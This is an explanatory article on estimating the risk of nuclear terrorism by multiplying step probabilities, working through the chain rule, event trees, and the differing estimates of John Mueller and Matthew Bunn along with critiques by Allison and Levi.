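# Multiplying step probabilities to estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism

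## What is being multiplied, and which rule of probability allows it?

The most serious form of nuclear terrorism is the detonation of a nuclear bomb by a non-state group, which has never happened. Several analysts have estimated its likelihood by splitting the plot into steps (or barriers), each an event that must turn out in the plotters' favor, then assigning each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities.

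The method has produced very different answers. The political scientist John Mueller, in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, counted 20 barriers and put the odds of getting past all of them at worse than one in three billion. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher and former White House adviser, arrived at a 29 percent chance of an attack somewhere in the world within ten years in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). Mueller's figure is the chance that one serious attempt ends in a nuclear explosion, while Bunn's covers a decade in which several attempts may take place. This difference in units explains almost none of the disagreement.

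Analysts usually estimate a probability by counting past events. Motor insurers, for example, know from accident records that young men crash more often. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) uses this example to show what a nuclear analyst lacks. Analysts multiply step probabilities because there are no attacks on record from which to calculate a frequency. There is little data even on the intermediate stages. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study for the US Congress, reports no known case in which terrorists had acquired a nuclear weapon or an improvised nuclear device, meaning a crude bomb made by a non-state group.

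The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. The case for splitting the question is that people may judge the pieces better than the whole. Governments have confirmed thefts of nuclear material, and at least two groups have tried to buy some, so an analyst has some evidence about parts of the plot. Bunn gives two further reasons. Separate factors make it easier to see where two people disagree, and they let a government see how the total changes when a policy changes one factor. He does not claim that this makes the answer reliable, and he invites readers who dislike his numbers to put in their own. Downes and Hobbs are more sceptical about the pieces. They point out that Bunn's figures for black-market purchase rest on the experience of two groups, neither of which got what it wanted.

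### From decision to delivery

A nuclear terrorism plot has four broad stages. A capable group decides to seek a nuclear bomb. It acquires a weapon or the material for one. If it has only the material, it builds a device. Then it delivers the bomb to a target and sets it off.

*Controlling Nuclear Warheads and Materials* (Bunn, Wier and Holdren, 2003) divides the same path into nine steps, which fit fairly easily into the four stages. Forming the group and choosing nuclear violence belong to the decision. The theft and the handover of the stolen goods to the group belong to acquisition. Moving the goods to a safe haven and making a usable weapon belong to building, which is also where Bunn's 2006 model puts that journey. The last three steps, from the border of the target country to the detonation, belong to delivery.

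Most analysts treat acquiring nuclear material as the main barrier because a terrorist group cannot make it. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium processed to a level usable in weapons, come from large industrial plants. The National Academies judge such plants to be beyond any non-state group, and call getting enough HEU the most difficult step towards an improvised device. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a record of Canada's parliament, Bunn said that more than 90 percent of the work and money in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, went into making the material. A group that steals or buys the material skips that step.

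States control nearly all of this material. According to the National Academies, a plot therefore needs a state's help, a failure of its controls or the collapse of the state itself. Governments can do most at the acquisition stage because they know where their stocks are, whereas after a theft they would have to search for the missing material. The difficulty of acquiring the material therefore depends on how well states guard it, which changes over time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026) found security conditions deteriorating sharply in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable material.

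Mueller accepts that the material is hard to get, but he thinks the later stages are very difficult too. His essay quotes two Swiss government physicists who doubt that a non-state group could build a bomb even if it had the material. This difference of opinion affects the product, which contains one small probability and a few moderate ones if acquisition is the only major obstacle, but many small ones if every stage is a major obstacle.

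### The chain rule

Two definitions come first. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B given that A has happened:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Two events are independent if the first makes no difference to the probability of the second, so that P(B|A) is simply P(B).

The law that permits the multiplication is the chain rule. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

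This is always true, whatever the events are and however they affect one another (so long as A and B can happen together, since otherwise the last term has no meaning). To see why, replace each conditional probability by its definition:

P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)]

Everything cancels except P(A and B and C). No assumption about the world has entered, and independence in particular has not.

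Independence matters when the probabilities being multiplied are unconditional, as in P(A) × P(B) × P(C). Suppose 1,000 candidates sit three exams, and half of them pass each one. Of the 500 who pass the first, 400 also pass the second, because people who are good at one exam tend to be good at the next. Of those 400, 360 pass the third. The chain rule gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is correct, since 360 of the 1,000 pass all three. Multiplying the overall pass rates gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is too low by a factor of nearly three.

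Multiplying the plain pass rates would give the right answer if the exams were independent. Then 250 of the 500 who passed the first exam would pass the second, and 125 of those would pass the third. The plain product can also be too high. If candidates who worked hard for the first exam had neglected the other two, fewer than 125 might pass all three.

A group cannot deliver a homemade bomb that it has not built, whereas a student who fails the first exam can still sit the third. Across all attempts, the overall probability of delivering a bomb therefore already includes the chances of acquiring the material and building the bomb, and multiplying it by those chances would count them twice. So when an analyst says that a group has a 70 percent chance of delivering its bomb, the number only makes sense as a conditional probability, the chance of delivery given that the group has a bomb.

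The same goes for Mueller's barriers. His one in three at, say, the fourteenth barrier has to mean one in three among attempts that have already cleared thirteen. The chain rule then allows him to multiply the probabilities even if the barriers are not independent. It guarantees a correct product if the conditional probabilities are correct, but it doesn't help anyone estimate them. A better objection is that the estimates may be wrong. An analyst asked about the fourteenth barrier may estimate the chance that an ordinary group would clear it without having faced the others, but a group that has cleared thirteen barriers is not ordinary.

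### Event trees

Analysts usually set out such a calculation as an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step. *Event trees*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, describes it as a tool that works forward from a single initiating event, through successes and failures, to a final state. In a terrorism model, the initiating event is often a group's decision to attack. Each branch has a probability conditional on everything before it on the path, so by the chain rule, the probability of the whole path is the product of its branch probabilities.

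A tree can also have several separate paths to the same outcome, and their probabilities add. Bunn's model has four ways to acquire a weapon or material: theft by outsiders, theft with the help of insiders, purchase on a black market, and a gift from a state. Bunn weights the chance of success on each route by how likely the group is to choose it, adds the four results, and then multiplies the sum by the chances of building and delivering a weapon. Mueller's 20 barriers describe one path, a homemade bomb from stolen material. He argues, without calculating their probabilities, that the other routes are even less promising. If he is right, leaving them out changes his estimate little.

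The tool comes from engineering. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen of MIT to estimate the chance of a major accident at a nuclear power plant. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes his plan to calculate and combine probabilities for countless chains of component failures. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, whose first appendix covers the use of event trees.

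Like the analysts of terrorism, Rasmussen's team had no past events to count, because no commercial plant had ever had a core meltdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history pages describe what happened to the study. An outside review praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the commission disowned the executive summary, which had presented very low probabilities with too much confidence. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. The study's reputation recovered, more because it had shown where a reactor was weak than because of its headline probabilities.

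The analogy with terrorism is only partial, however. A meltdown may be unprecedented, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. Even so, the reactor engineers complained of limited data, and an analyst of nuclear plots has far less. Terrorists, unlike pumps, can also adapt to new security measures, and this is the centre of Downes and Hobbs's criticism of event trees for terrorism.

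### From one attempt to ten years

So far the product gives a probability per attempt. To get a probability for a year or a decade, the analyst also needs the number of attempts in that period. Bunn uses this number to account for the first of the four stages, the decision. He counts acquisition attempts, meaning significant efforts by a terrorist group to obtain a nuclear weapon or the material for one.

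Call the per-attempt probability p. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If there are n attempts, all with the same p and independent of each other, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attempt succeeds only if every step goes right for the plotters (it is conjunctive), so adding steps lowers the estimate, because each one multiplies it by a conditional probability that can't exceed 1. Over a decade, one successful attempt is enough (the risk is disjunctive), so the estimate rises with the number of attempts.

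In Bunn's example p is 0.056 and there are 0.6 attempts a year, from two groups that each have a 30 percent chance of trying. The yearly probability is 1 − 0.944^0.6 = 0.034, or 3.4 percent. (The printed equation has .056 where 1 − .056 belongs, but the result is right.) The exponent 0.6 is an average number of attempts. A stricter calculation, in which each group either tries or does not, gives 3.3 percent, so using the average makes little difference here. Over ten years the probability is 1 − 0.966^10 = 0.29. Treating the decade as six attempts gives the same answer, 1 − 0.944^6 = 0.29.

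Adding the yearly chances would give 34 percent, which is too high because it counts a decade with two attacks twice. This error is negligible when the yearly chances are very small. Mueller's essay cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who turned a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 into 1 in 10,000 over ten years and 1 in 5,000 over twenty. Sunstein multiplied the yearly risk by the number of years, and the exact formula gives practically the same results.

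Published work sometimes mixes up these units. Downes and Hobbs report that expert estimates of the annual probability run from one in three billion to more than one in two. The lower figure is Mueller's, but his essay gives it per attempt. They take the upper figure from a 2004 book by Graham Allison, which Bunn cites for estimates covering the next decade. The period matters a great deal at that end of the range, because an even chance over ten years is about 6.7 percent a year, while an even chance every year would make an attack within ten years 99.9 percent likely.

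Mueller gives no rate of attempts, but nothing prevents a reader from borrowing Bunn's. With 0.6 attempts a year for both, the comparison looks like this:

| | Per attempt | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunn | 5.6 percent | 3.4 percent | 29 percent |
| Mueller, at one in three per barrier | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 5.8 billion | 1 in 580 million |

The ten-year figures still differ by a factor of about 170 million. Terrorists would have to make about 1.2 billion attempts in a decade for Mueller's odds to produce a 29 percent chance of an attack.

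## How did John Mueller reach odds of one in three billion?

Mueller presented the calculation in his paper *The Atomic Terrorist: Assessing the Likelihood* at the University of Chicago in January 2008. The paper already included the 20 steps and both of his results, one in a million and one in three billion. A Reason column from the period, *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?*, repeated his conclusion that the likelihood of a terrorist bomb "seems to be vanishingly small".

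Mueller (2010) makes the argument over two chapters of *Atomic Obsession*, first telling the plot as a story, obstacle by obstacle, then putting the obstacles in a table and multiplying the probabilities. His essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* is a shorter version with the same numbers, but it lacks the book's warnings. In the book he calls the exercise "tentative and exploratory", or perhaps just illustrative, and tells readers who distrust such exercises that they can skip it. In the essay he simply writes that it is possible to calculate the chances, and gives the two results.

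Mueller objects to how writers on nuclear terrorism use the phrase "not impossible". He says they consider the obstacles one at a time, find that a determined group could get past each of them, and leave the reader with the impression that the whole plot is feasible. He argues that a long series of steps can be close to impossible even when no single step is. This is correct as arithmetic, but people dispute how hard each step is.

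### Twenty barriers

The table describes the scenario that most experts consider the most likely, in which a group obtains HEU with the help of insiders, builds a bomb in another country and smuggles it to the target. Mueller lists the barriers in the order the group would face them, but they can also be grouped fairly well by subject.

Five of the 20 steps concern the material. The group has to find a poorly secured source, enter the area unnoticed, get enough material of the right quality, and move it across the country and over a border. Eight concern people and secrecy. Insiders must take the bribe and stay loyal, nobody at home may miss the skilled team, nobody may leak the plan, neighbours and police must not notice it, and collaborators in the target country must be reliable. Only three concern construction, which covers the workshop, the design and the manufacture. The remaining four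 concern delivery, from moving the finished bomb out of the workshop to setting it off.

Mueller thinks the list makes the terrorists' task look easier than it is, because making the bomb, which almost everyone considers difficult, takes up only one or two entries. He also says he could have made the list longer. One entry requires that the material not be a fraud, police bait, or too poor to use, which he says could as easily be three entries. If he had split it and given each part one chance in three, his final odds would have been nine times longer, even though the plot would be the same.

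Mueller also relies on the difficulty of finding the right people and keeping a plot secret when he answers those who point out that the attacks of September 11, 2001, looked improbable beforehand too. He argues that the hijackers had a much easier task. There were only nineteen of them, most needed little besides loyalty, they never had to trust criminals or strangers, and the operation took a few hours. A nuclear plot would need people who were both loyal and highly skilled, would depend on criminals, and would have to stay secret for months or years.

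### The multiplication

Mueller gives every barrier the same probability. At one in two, the result is

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

and at one in three it is

(1/3)^20 = 1/3,486,784,401.

Both are probabilities per attempt. Mueller says he deliberately biased the 50 percent figure in the terrorists' favour, and that the true odds are surely much worse for almost all the barriers. He calls one in three only "somewhat more realistic". His argument is that even the generous 50 percent assumption gives the terrorists a one in a million chance of success.

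Mueller considers giving each barrier its own probability but doesn't do it. He allows that terrorists might have a better than even chance at a couple of barriers, such as avoiding accidental leaks. But he expects these to be outweighed by barriers where success is very unlikely, such as keeping the insiders loyal, carrying out the theft and completing the manufacturing process without serious mistakes, so the overall probability would be about the same or smaller.

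Mueller also defends the multiplication by saying that he tried to make the barriers independent, or nearly so. The chain rule works without independence if each probability is conditional on clearing the earlier barriers, but he never says whether his one in three is meant that way. He concedes that the barriers interact to some extent. For example, a group that recruits for loyalty rather than skill is more likely to stay hidden and less likely to build a bomb that works. He answers that such corrections hardly matter, because even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the odds would still be one in 3.5 million.

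A thousandfold allowance, spread over 20 barriers, raises each probability only from 33 percent to 47 percent. Nobody can estimate the loyalty of a bribed insider to within 14 percentage points, so an error of that size is quite possible.

### More attempts and other routes

Mueller also calculates the odds for several groups trying, or one group trying repeatedly. He considers hundreds of attempts unrealistic but can imagine "a dozen or so", though he does not calculate the odds for that number.

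| Number of attempts | At one in two per barrier | At one in three per barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 12 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 291 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 35 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 3.5 million |

He adds that later attempts would probably be less likely to succeed than earlier ones, because the authorities can close the gap that each foiled plot reveals. He does not weigh this against what later plotters might learn from the same failure.

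Mueller admits in a note that it is unclear what counts as a "concerted" attempt. It has to be more than looking up uranium on the internet, but he finds it hard to say how much more. The definition affects both the number of attempts and their average chance of success, because counting half-hearted inquiries would add many attempts, nearly all hopeless, to the very few well-funded efforts that have a real source of material.

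The table leaves out two other ways to get a bomb, a gift from a state and the theft of a finished weapon. Mueller agrees that a gift would remove most of the barriers, but says it would add a very large one, because a government would have to trust terrorists with one of its bombs, knowing that investigators might trace it back. He says theft would be hard because states guard their weapons closely and few insiders could help. In the essay, he adds that even if a nuclear state collapsed, the guards would probably stay at their posts, since a stolen bomb might go off in their own country.

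Ranking both other routes below the homemade bomb is a strong claim, because each must then have less than one chance in 3.5 billion. Suppose that a group with a donated bomb still faces the last five barriers, at one in three each. The chance of the donation must then be below one in 14 million for this route to be less likely than the homemade bomb. Mueller doesn't estimate that chance. He relies on the general agreement among experts that the homemade bomb is the most probable route, but many of those experts also think it vastly more probable than he does. Since he rejects their estimate for the homemade bomb, he needs a separate argument for keeping their ranking of the other routes.

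### Levi's use of the same arithmetic

Michael Levi, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a related argument in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007). His "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism" holds that what can go wrong for the terrorists might go wrong. Potter's review of the book, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, explains that the plotters must succeed at every stage, so a defence needs to stop them at only one.

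To support his case, Mueller quotes a numerical example from Levi. If terrorists face only ten barriers and have an 80 percent chance of overcoming each, their chance of success is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent (Mueller rounds it to 10). Levi suggests that a group facing such odds might decide a nuclear plot was not worth seriously trying.

An 11 percent chance per attempt is nearly twice Bunn's 5.6 percent, and with Bunn's six attempts in a decade it would give a 49 percent chance of at least one explosion. Levi meant the example as an illustration with generous inputs, not as an estimate, but it shows that listing barriers and multiplying does not by itself produce a tiny probability. Mueller accepts that odds of this size are "not necessarily prohibitive", though he thinks they would look very poor to someone staking everything on success.

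Levi instead applied the arithmetic to the design of layered defences. According to a summary of his book launch by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, slightly raising the chance of failure at each stage can substantially reduce the total risk. In his example, lowering the terrorists' chance of passing each barrier from 80 to 75 percent cuts their overall chance of success from 11 percent to under 6, so no single layer has to be good. Potter reports that Levi therefore wanted governments to plan their defences as one system, from the security of stockpiles to intelligence and border controls. Levi also thought a visible chance of failure may stop terrorists from starting, because many groups accept death but avoid operations that are likely to fail.

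This purpose does not require knowing the total. Levi distrusted attempts to calculate it and, according to Mueller, thought that a quantitative treatment of such a complex plot normally becomes "intractable or meaningless". In *More Nuclear Terrorism*, a blog post about a 2007 debate between Levi and Graham Allison, Lewis quotes Levi as doubting that anyone knows how likely an attack is, and as suspecting that the exact answer isn't very important because even a small chance of catastrophe deserves concern. Mueller needs the total to be very small, because he wants to show that the risk is low enough to accept, or at least to give lower priority. He supports some of the same measures, including better security for Russian stocks, but considers them much less urgent than their advocates do.

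### Allison's objections to the list

Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, replied to the 2008 paper in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009). He objects that Mueller misunderstands how analysts use this method to assess risk.

He says some of the steps must be complete before a group can try to acquire material, so their probability within an attempt is 100 percent. He does not name these steps, but recruiting the technical team might be one. The objection is sound if an attempt begins with acquisition, as it does in Bunn's model. The early steps then reduce the number of attempts instead of the chance that each one succeeds, because a group that fails at them never makes an attempt. The yearly risk is the same either way, as long as the analyst is consistent. Combining Mueller's odds with Bunn's number of attempts may count the early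 steps twice, which would make the risk look smaller than Mueller's own assumptions imply.

Allison also calls some steps unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team already waiting in the target country. If a plot can go ahead without a step, that step should not reduce the plot's probability. Mueller partly concedes this in his book, noting that if the bomb went off aboard a ship in port, the last four barriers would partly merge.

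Even if Allison could strike out seven of the 20 barriers, a one-in-three chance of clearing each of the rest would still give odds of one in 1.6 million. He would have to strike out about seventeen to reach Bunn's per-attempt figure. So errors in the list alone can explain only part of the gap, and the one in three would have to be wrong as well to explain the rest.

Allison's third objection is to the probabilities themselves. In Mueller's scenario, the thieves are pursued as they leave with the material, and the police are later on high alert while the team works. Both depend on someone noticing the theft. Allison cites 18 recorded incidents of trafficking in HEU or plutonium, and says that nobody had reported the seized material missing in any of them. (Bunn, whose testimony Allison quotes in the same article, makes the slightly weaker claim that this was true in "nearly all" cases.)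 If nobody knows about the theft, there is no pursuit, reward money or special alert, so several barriers become easier to overcome at the same time.

The evidence is limited because the 18 incidents are cases in which the authorities did recover material. Mueller's paper also put the known thefts of HEU over ten years at under 16 pounds in total, too little for a bomb, and a larger loss might be easier to notice. Still, the objection identifies a real weakness, and Mueller's own policy advice supports it. In the book he ranks reliable inventories, which would let authorities detect a loss immediately, almost as high as securing the material, and this advice would have little point if authorities could already count on noticing a loss.

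Mueller seems not to have replied directly to the 2009 article. The publication list he compiled to accompany *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller 2012) includes a 2007 response to letters from Allison and others, but no reply to the article.

### Why one in three?

Mueller cites no data, such as past plots, a survey of experts or comparable crimes, for the one-in-three chance per barrier, and he openly treats it as a rough estimate. He describes one in ten per barrier as "still entirely realistic", which would make the overall odds one in 100 quintillion (a 1 followed by 20 zeros), about 95 trillion times smaller than the odds he gets at 50 percent per barrier. The apparent precision of one in 3,486,784,401 comes from the multiplication, not from evidence about terrorism.

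A uniform number is easier to judge when applied to a whole stretch of the plot. In a note, Mueller matches his barriers to three of Bunn's probabilities, which he considers "wildly favorable to the terrorists". Multiplying his own figures over the same barriers gives this comparison:

| Part of the plot | Mueller at one in two | Mueller at one in three | Bunn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining material through insiders (barriers 1 to 5) | 1 in 32 | 1 in 243 | 30 percent |
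| Building the bomb in secret (barriers 8 to 15) | 1 in 256 | 1 in 6,561 | 40 percent |
| Delivering and detonating it (barriers 16 to 20) | 1 in 32 | 1 in 243 | 70 percent |

The widest gap is in the building stage, where Mueller believed he had been generous. He assigned only one or two barriers to making the bomb itself, but added others for the workshop, the team, the neighbours and the police. With a one in three chance of overcoming each barrier, a group that already has the material safely across the border would have a 1 in 6,561 chance of building a bomb.

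Expert opinion does not settle whether that is reasonable. On Mueller's side, Stephen Younger, a former director of nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, calls it "far-fetched at best" that an isolated terrorist group could make a bomb. But Allison cites a 2005 US government commission, which reported that the intelligence community thought al-Qaeda could make a crude device if it obtained the material. Neither judgement includes a number, and "far-fetched" could fairly describe a chance of one in 50, which is 130 times Mueller's figure.

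The delivery steps can at least be compared with measured rates. Potter's review cites an estimate from Levi's book that cocaine leaving South America for the United States had a 35 to 70 percent chance of arriving. Mueller cites the same book but gives 35 to 70 percent as the share that fails to arrive. One of them has evidently reversed the figure, but on either reading roughly a third or more gets through. Mueller's one in three would therefore be a defensible, if rather low, guess for the entire journey. He applies it separately to leaving the workshop area, travelling to the target country and getting in, which gives a combined chance of one in 27.

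Cocaine smuggling is an imperfect guide to the odds of smuggling a bomb. Drug smugglers know the trade, and some might refuse to carry a bomb or might betray the plotters. Mueller also points out that a drug smuggler can tolerate losing part of the cargo, whereas terrorists with one bomb would lose everything. That gives them good reason to hesitate before sending it, but it does not lower the chance that a single shipment arrives.

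By the end of the chapter Mueller makes a much weaker claim, that the chances are not necessarily one in 3.5 billion but are nothing like one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. With 20 barriers, the overall chance is below one in a thousand only if the terrorists' chance at each barrier averages less than about 71 percent (a geometric average, since the chances are multiplied). An average below 71 percent is far easier to defend than one in three, but by Mueller's own reckoning Bunn's inputs imply nearly 90 percent at each barrier in the building stage and well over 90 percent in delivery.

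## How did Matthew Bunn reach 29 percent in ten years?

Unlike Mueller, who gave twenty barriers the same probability, Bunn uses only a few stages, gives each its own numbers, and discusses the evidence for most of them. Bunn begins his 2006 article by asking how big the risk of nuclear terrorism is and which policies would reduce it most. He says nobody can calculate the answers reliably, because the factors are too uncertain and volatile. Informed observers had put the chance of a nuclear attack on a major city within ten years between 1 and 50 percent. Bunn offers his own inputs only as "one plausible estimate".

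Bunn wanted to improve on older models by assuming that a few groups make a few attempts to get bomb material, which he thinks is more realistic. One earlier analyst had given every facility with bomb material a fixed chance of theft, so the total risk rose with the number of facilities. Another had made the risk proportional to the amount of material. On Bunn's assumption, a site with material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than a site with material for ten, and extra sites matter mainly because one of them may have poor security.

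### The structure of the model

The model starts with the groups that have decided on nuclear violence and are capable enough to have some chance of success. Each group has a probability of making an acquisition attempt in a given year, and the sum of these probabilities is the expected number of attempts per year, A.

An attempt follows one of Bunn's four routes (outsider theft, insider theft, the black market or a state), which he separates because different policies would block them. If outsiders and insiders work together, he counts the theft as an insider theft, since the group still has to win over somebody with authorised access. The chance that an attempt ends in an explosion is:

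p = (share × chance of success, summed over the four routes) × chance of building × chance of delivering

The building step includes moving the material to a place where the group can work on it and making a bomb that functions. The delivery step includes the group's decision to use the bomb and its ability to get the bomb to the target and set it off.

Bunn adds the probabilities for the different routes because each attempt takes only one of them. He then multiplies by the probabilities of building and delivering a bomb, since a group must do both. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and there are A attempts in a year, the probability that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − (1 − p)^A.

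Bunn's equations allow every group and every attempt to have different probabilities. In his worked example he makes them all alike, with these values:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Groups | 2 |
| Chance that a group makes an acquisition attempt in a given year | 0.3 |
| Share of attempts by outsider theft | 0.2 |
| Share of attempts by insider theft | 0.3 |
| Share of attempts on the black market | 0.3 |
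| Share of attempts aimed at a state | 0.2 |
| Chance that an outsider theft succeeds | 0.2 |
| Chance that an insider theft succeeds | 0.3 |
| Chance that a black-market purchase succeeds | 0.2 |
| Chance that a state provides a weapon or material | 0.05 |
| Chance of building a working bomb | 0.4 |
| Chance of delivering and detonating it | 0.7 |
| Cost of an attack | $4 trillion |

The calculation then takes five lines:

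Attempts per year: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6

Acquisition: 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.20

Per attempt: 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

Per year: 1 − 0.944^0.6 = 0.034

Over ten years: 1 − 0.966^10 = 0.29

In Bunn's model, an attempt has a 20 percent chance of obtaining a weapon or enough material, and insider theft accounts for 9 of those 20 percentage points. Of the attempts that get this far, 28 percent end in an explosion.

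The article misprints the term for the state route as 0.2 × 0.5, although its list of inputs gives 0.05. With 0.5, the per-attempt probability would be 0.081 and the ten-year figure about 40 percent, so Bunn evidently used 0.05 to reach 29 percent.

The fractional exponent of 0.6 barely affects the result. A more standard treatment uses the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen at random at a known average rate. The chance of a year without a successful attempt is then e^(−0.6 × 0.056), which gives a yearly risk of 3.3 percent and a ten-year risk of 28.5 percent. Bunn also limits each group to one serious attempt a year, but he notes that a modeller could relax this by using months or weeks instead. As the unit of time shrinks, the result approaches the Poisson version, so this limit hardly matters either.

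The $4 trillion covers the immediate destruction and part of the economic and political aftermath. Multiplying it by the ten-year probability gives an expected loss of $1.17 trillion per decade. Bunn uses this to argue that action would be justified even if the probability were much lower, since a 1 percent chance over ten years would still mean an expected loss of $40 billion. With Mueller's one-in-three odds of overcoming each barrier, the expected loss would be about $7,000.

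### The evidence for the inputs

Bunn thinks there is a reasonably strong case that no group was both willing and able to attempt nuclear terrorism before the late 1980s, when al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, began to form. For 2006, he estimates that there were one or two such groups. Al-Qaeda is his main candidate, and some Chechen groups are possible. His example uses two groups. With one, the ten-year probability would be 16 percent instead of 29.

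Bunn counts three to six known attempts in the previous fifteen years. Divided between two groups, that is a rate of 10 to 20 percent per group per year. He raises the rate to 30 percent because he supposes that a substantial number of attempts went undetected. At that rate, the two groups would have made nine attempts in fifteen years, so his example implies that three to six went unnoticed. This is quite possible, since plotters have good reason to hide, but without the undetected attempts the ten-year probability would be 11 to 21 percent instead of 29 percent.

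As far as anyone knows, all those earlier attempts had failed. If each had a one in five chance of obtaining a weapon or enough material, as in the example, then three to six attempts would all fail between 26 and 51 percent of the time, and nine would all fail 13 percent of the time. Bunn's numbers were therefore compatible with the record, but lower ones fit it better.

On outsider theft, Bunn knows of no confirmed case in which terrorists attacked a nuclear site or transport clearly to steal a weapon or material. This puzzles him because security at some sites was so weak that terrorists could have overcome it with abilities they had already shown elsewhere. He suggests that they may not have known which sites held suitable material, or may have expected an open attack to set off an intense hunt. There have been confirmed thefts by insiders, but terrorists do not appear to have instigated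 any of them. The closest case he cites was revealed in a 2003 Russian trial and involved a businessman who had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium on behalf of a foreign client. Bunn says this case may have had a link to terrorists.

He concludes that outsider and insider theft each presumably make up a small share of attempts, while the black-market share is fairly large, because both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo tried to buy. The example is inconsistent with this, since it assigns half of all attempts to the two kinds of theft together and 30 percent to the black market. The four shares must add up to 1, so small shares for theft and for states would leave the black market with most of the attempts.

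Correcting this would barely change the total. If 70 percent of attempts went through the black market and 10 percent through each of the other routes, the ten-year probability would still round to 29 percent, because the black market's 20 percent chance of success happens to equal the average over all four routes in Bunn's example. But the total would then depend heavily on that 20 percent figure, which Bunn has doubts about.

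A black-market purchase requires a seller who has the goods and a deal between that seller and a terrorist group. Confirmed seizures of stolen material show that sellers exist, but none of the known cases seems to have involved a real buyer or come close to a sale. Each side has to worry that the other is a swindler, a killer or a government agent. Bunn warns that these cases may be unrepresentative, because competent thieves with good connections may never get caught. He admits that his 20 percent estimate "may seem too high" after so many attempts to sell worthless goods as bomb material, though he expects sophisticated buyers to become harder to fool. Lowering the estimate to 10 percent would reduce the ten-year probability from 29 to 25 percent in his example. If 70 percent of attempts took this route, the same change would reduce the probability to 19 percent.

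The 0.3 for the black market is a share of attempts, but Downes and Hobbs, who also object to the thin evidence for these inputs, misread it as an annual likelihood of about 30 percent. The chance that a given group turns to the black market in a given year is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent.

Bunn also wonders whether 20 percent is too high for the share of attempts that seek a state's help, because he knows of no historical evidence that any group has tried this. He gives such attempts only a 5 percent chance of success, for much the same reasons as Mueller, and adds that retaliation would almost certainly destroy a government that investigators identified as the source. But if groups tried the more promising routes instead, the risk would not fall. Spreading the state attempts over the other three routes, in proportion to their present shares, would raise the ten-year probability from 29 to 34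 percent.

The least supported inputs are the 0.4 probability of building a bomb and the 0.7 probability of delivering it, which apply to every attempt. For building, Bunn cites a 1977 study in which the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, judged that a small group could potentially make a crude bomb if it had the material. For delivery, he argues that border controls offer limited protection, and compares them to a football team defending its own goal line when the line is thousands of kilometres long. These are reasons to think that neither probability is tiny, but not reasons to choose 0.4 and 0.7 over, say, 0.2 and 0.5, which would reduce the ten-year probability to 11 percent.

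### The match with the Lugar survey

A year before Bunn's article, a survey of security experts had produced the same 29 percent. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported the views of 85 of the 132 experts he had approached as chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee. Of these, 79 estimated the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years, and their average was 29.2 percent. Bunn's calculation also gives 29.2 percent to one decimal place, but he says the match is a coincidence.

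That is believable, because Bunn was not among the respondents, all his inputs are round numbers, and a small change to almost any of them would have spoiled the match. But he knew of the survey by the time he published, and anyone choosing a dozen inputs would find it hard not to notice whether the result looks reasonable.

The match with Lugar's survey does little to confirm Bunn's estimate. Lugar asked about attacks by governments as well as terrorists, although 79 percent of his experts thought terrorists were the more likely attackers. Four respondents put the chance at 100 percent, and without them the average would be about 25 percent. The median was 20 percent. Lugar did not intend the survey as a scientific poll.

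The survey results also differ from Bunn's example on how terrorists would get the material. About three quarters of the respondents chose the black market as the most likely source, alone or together with another. In Bunn's example, theft accounts for 65 percent of successful acquisitions and the black market for 30 percent. Downes and Hobbs consider the survey's black-market result meaningless as a description of terrorist behaviour because the answer depends on unstated assumptions about the group and the plot, an objection that also applies to Bunn's 29.2 percent.

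### Changing the inputs

Bunn cares more about what would change the total than about the total itself, and he works through several changes to show how the model can compare policies.

Bunn first halves the chance of success on every acquisition route and the chance of building a bomb. This cuts the per-attempt probability by three quarters, to 1.4 percent, which gives 0.8 percent a year and 8 percent over ten years. Some analysts favoured a ten-year figure of 1 percent. With six attempts in a decade, that would require a per-attempt probability of 0.17 percent, about 33 times lower than in Bunn's original example. Bunn notes that the ten-year figure would also fall if groups made fewer attempts because they thought their chances were too low.

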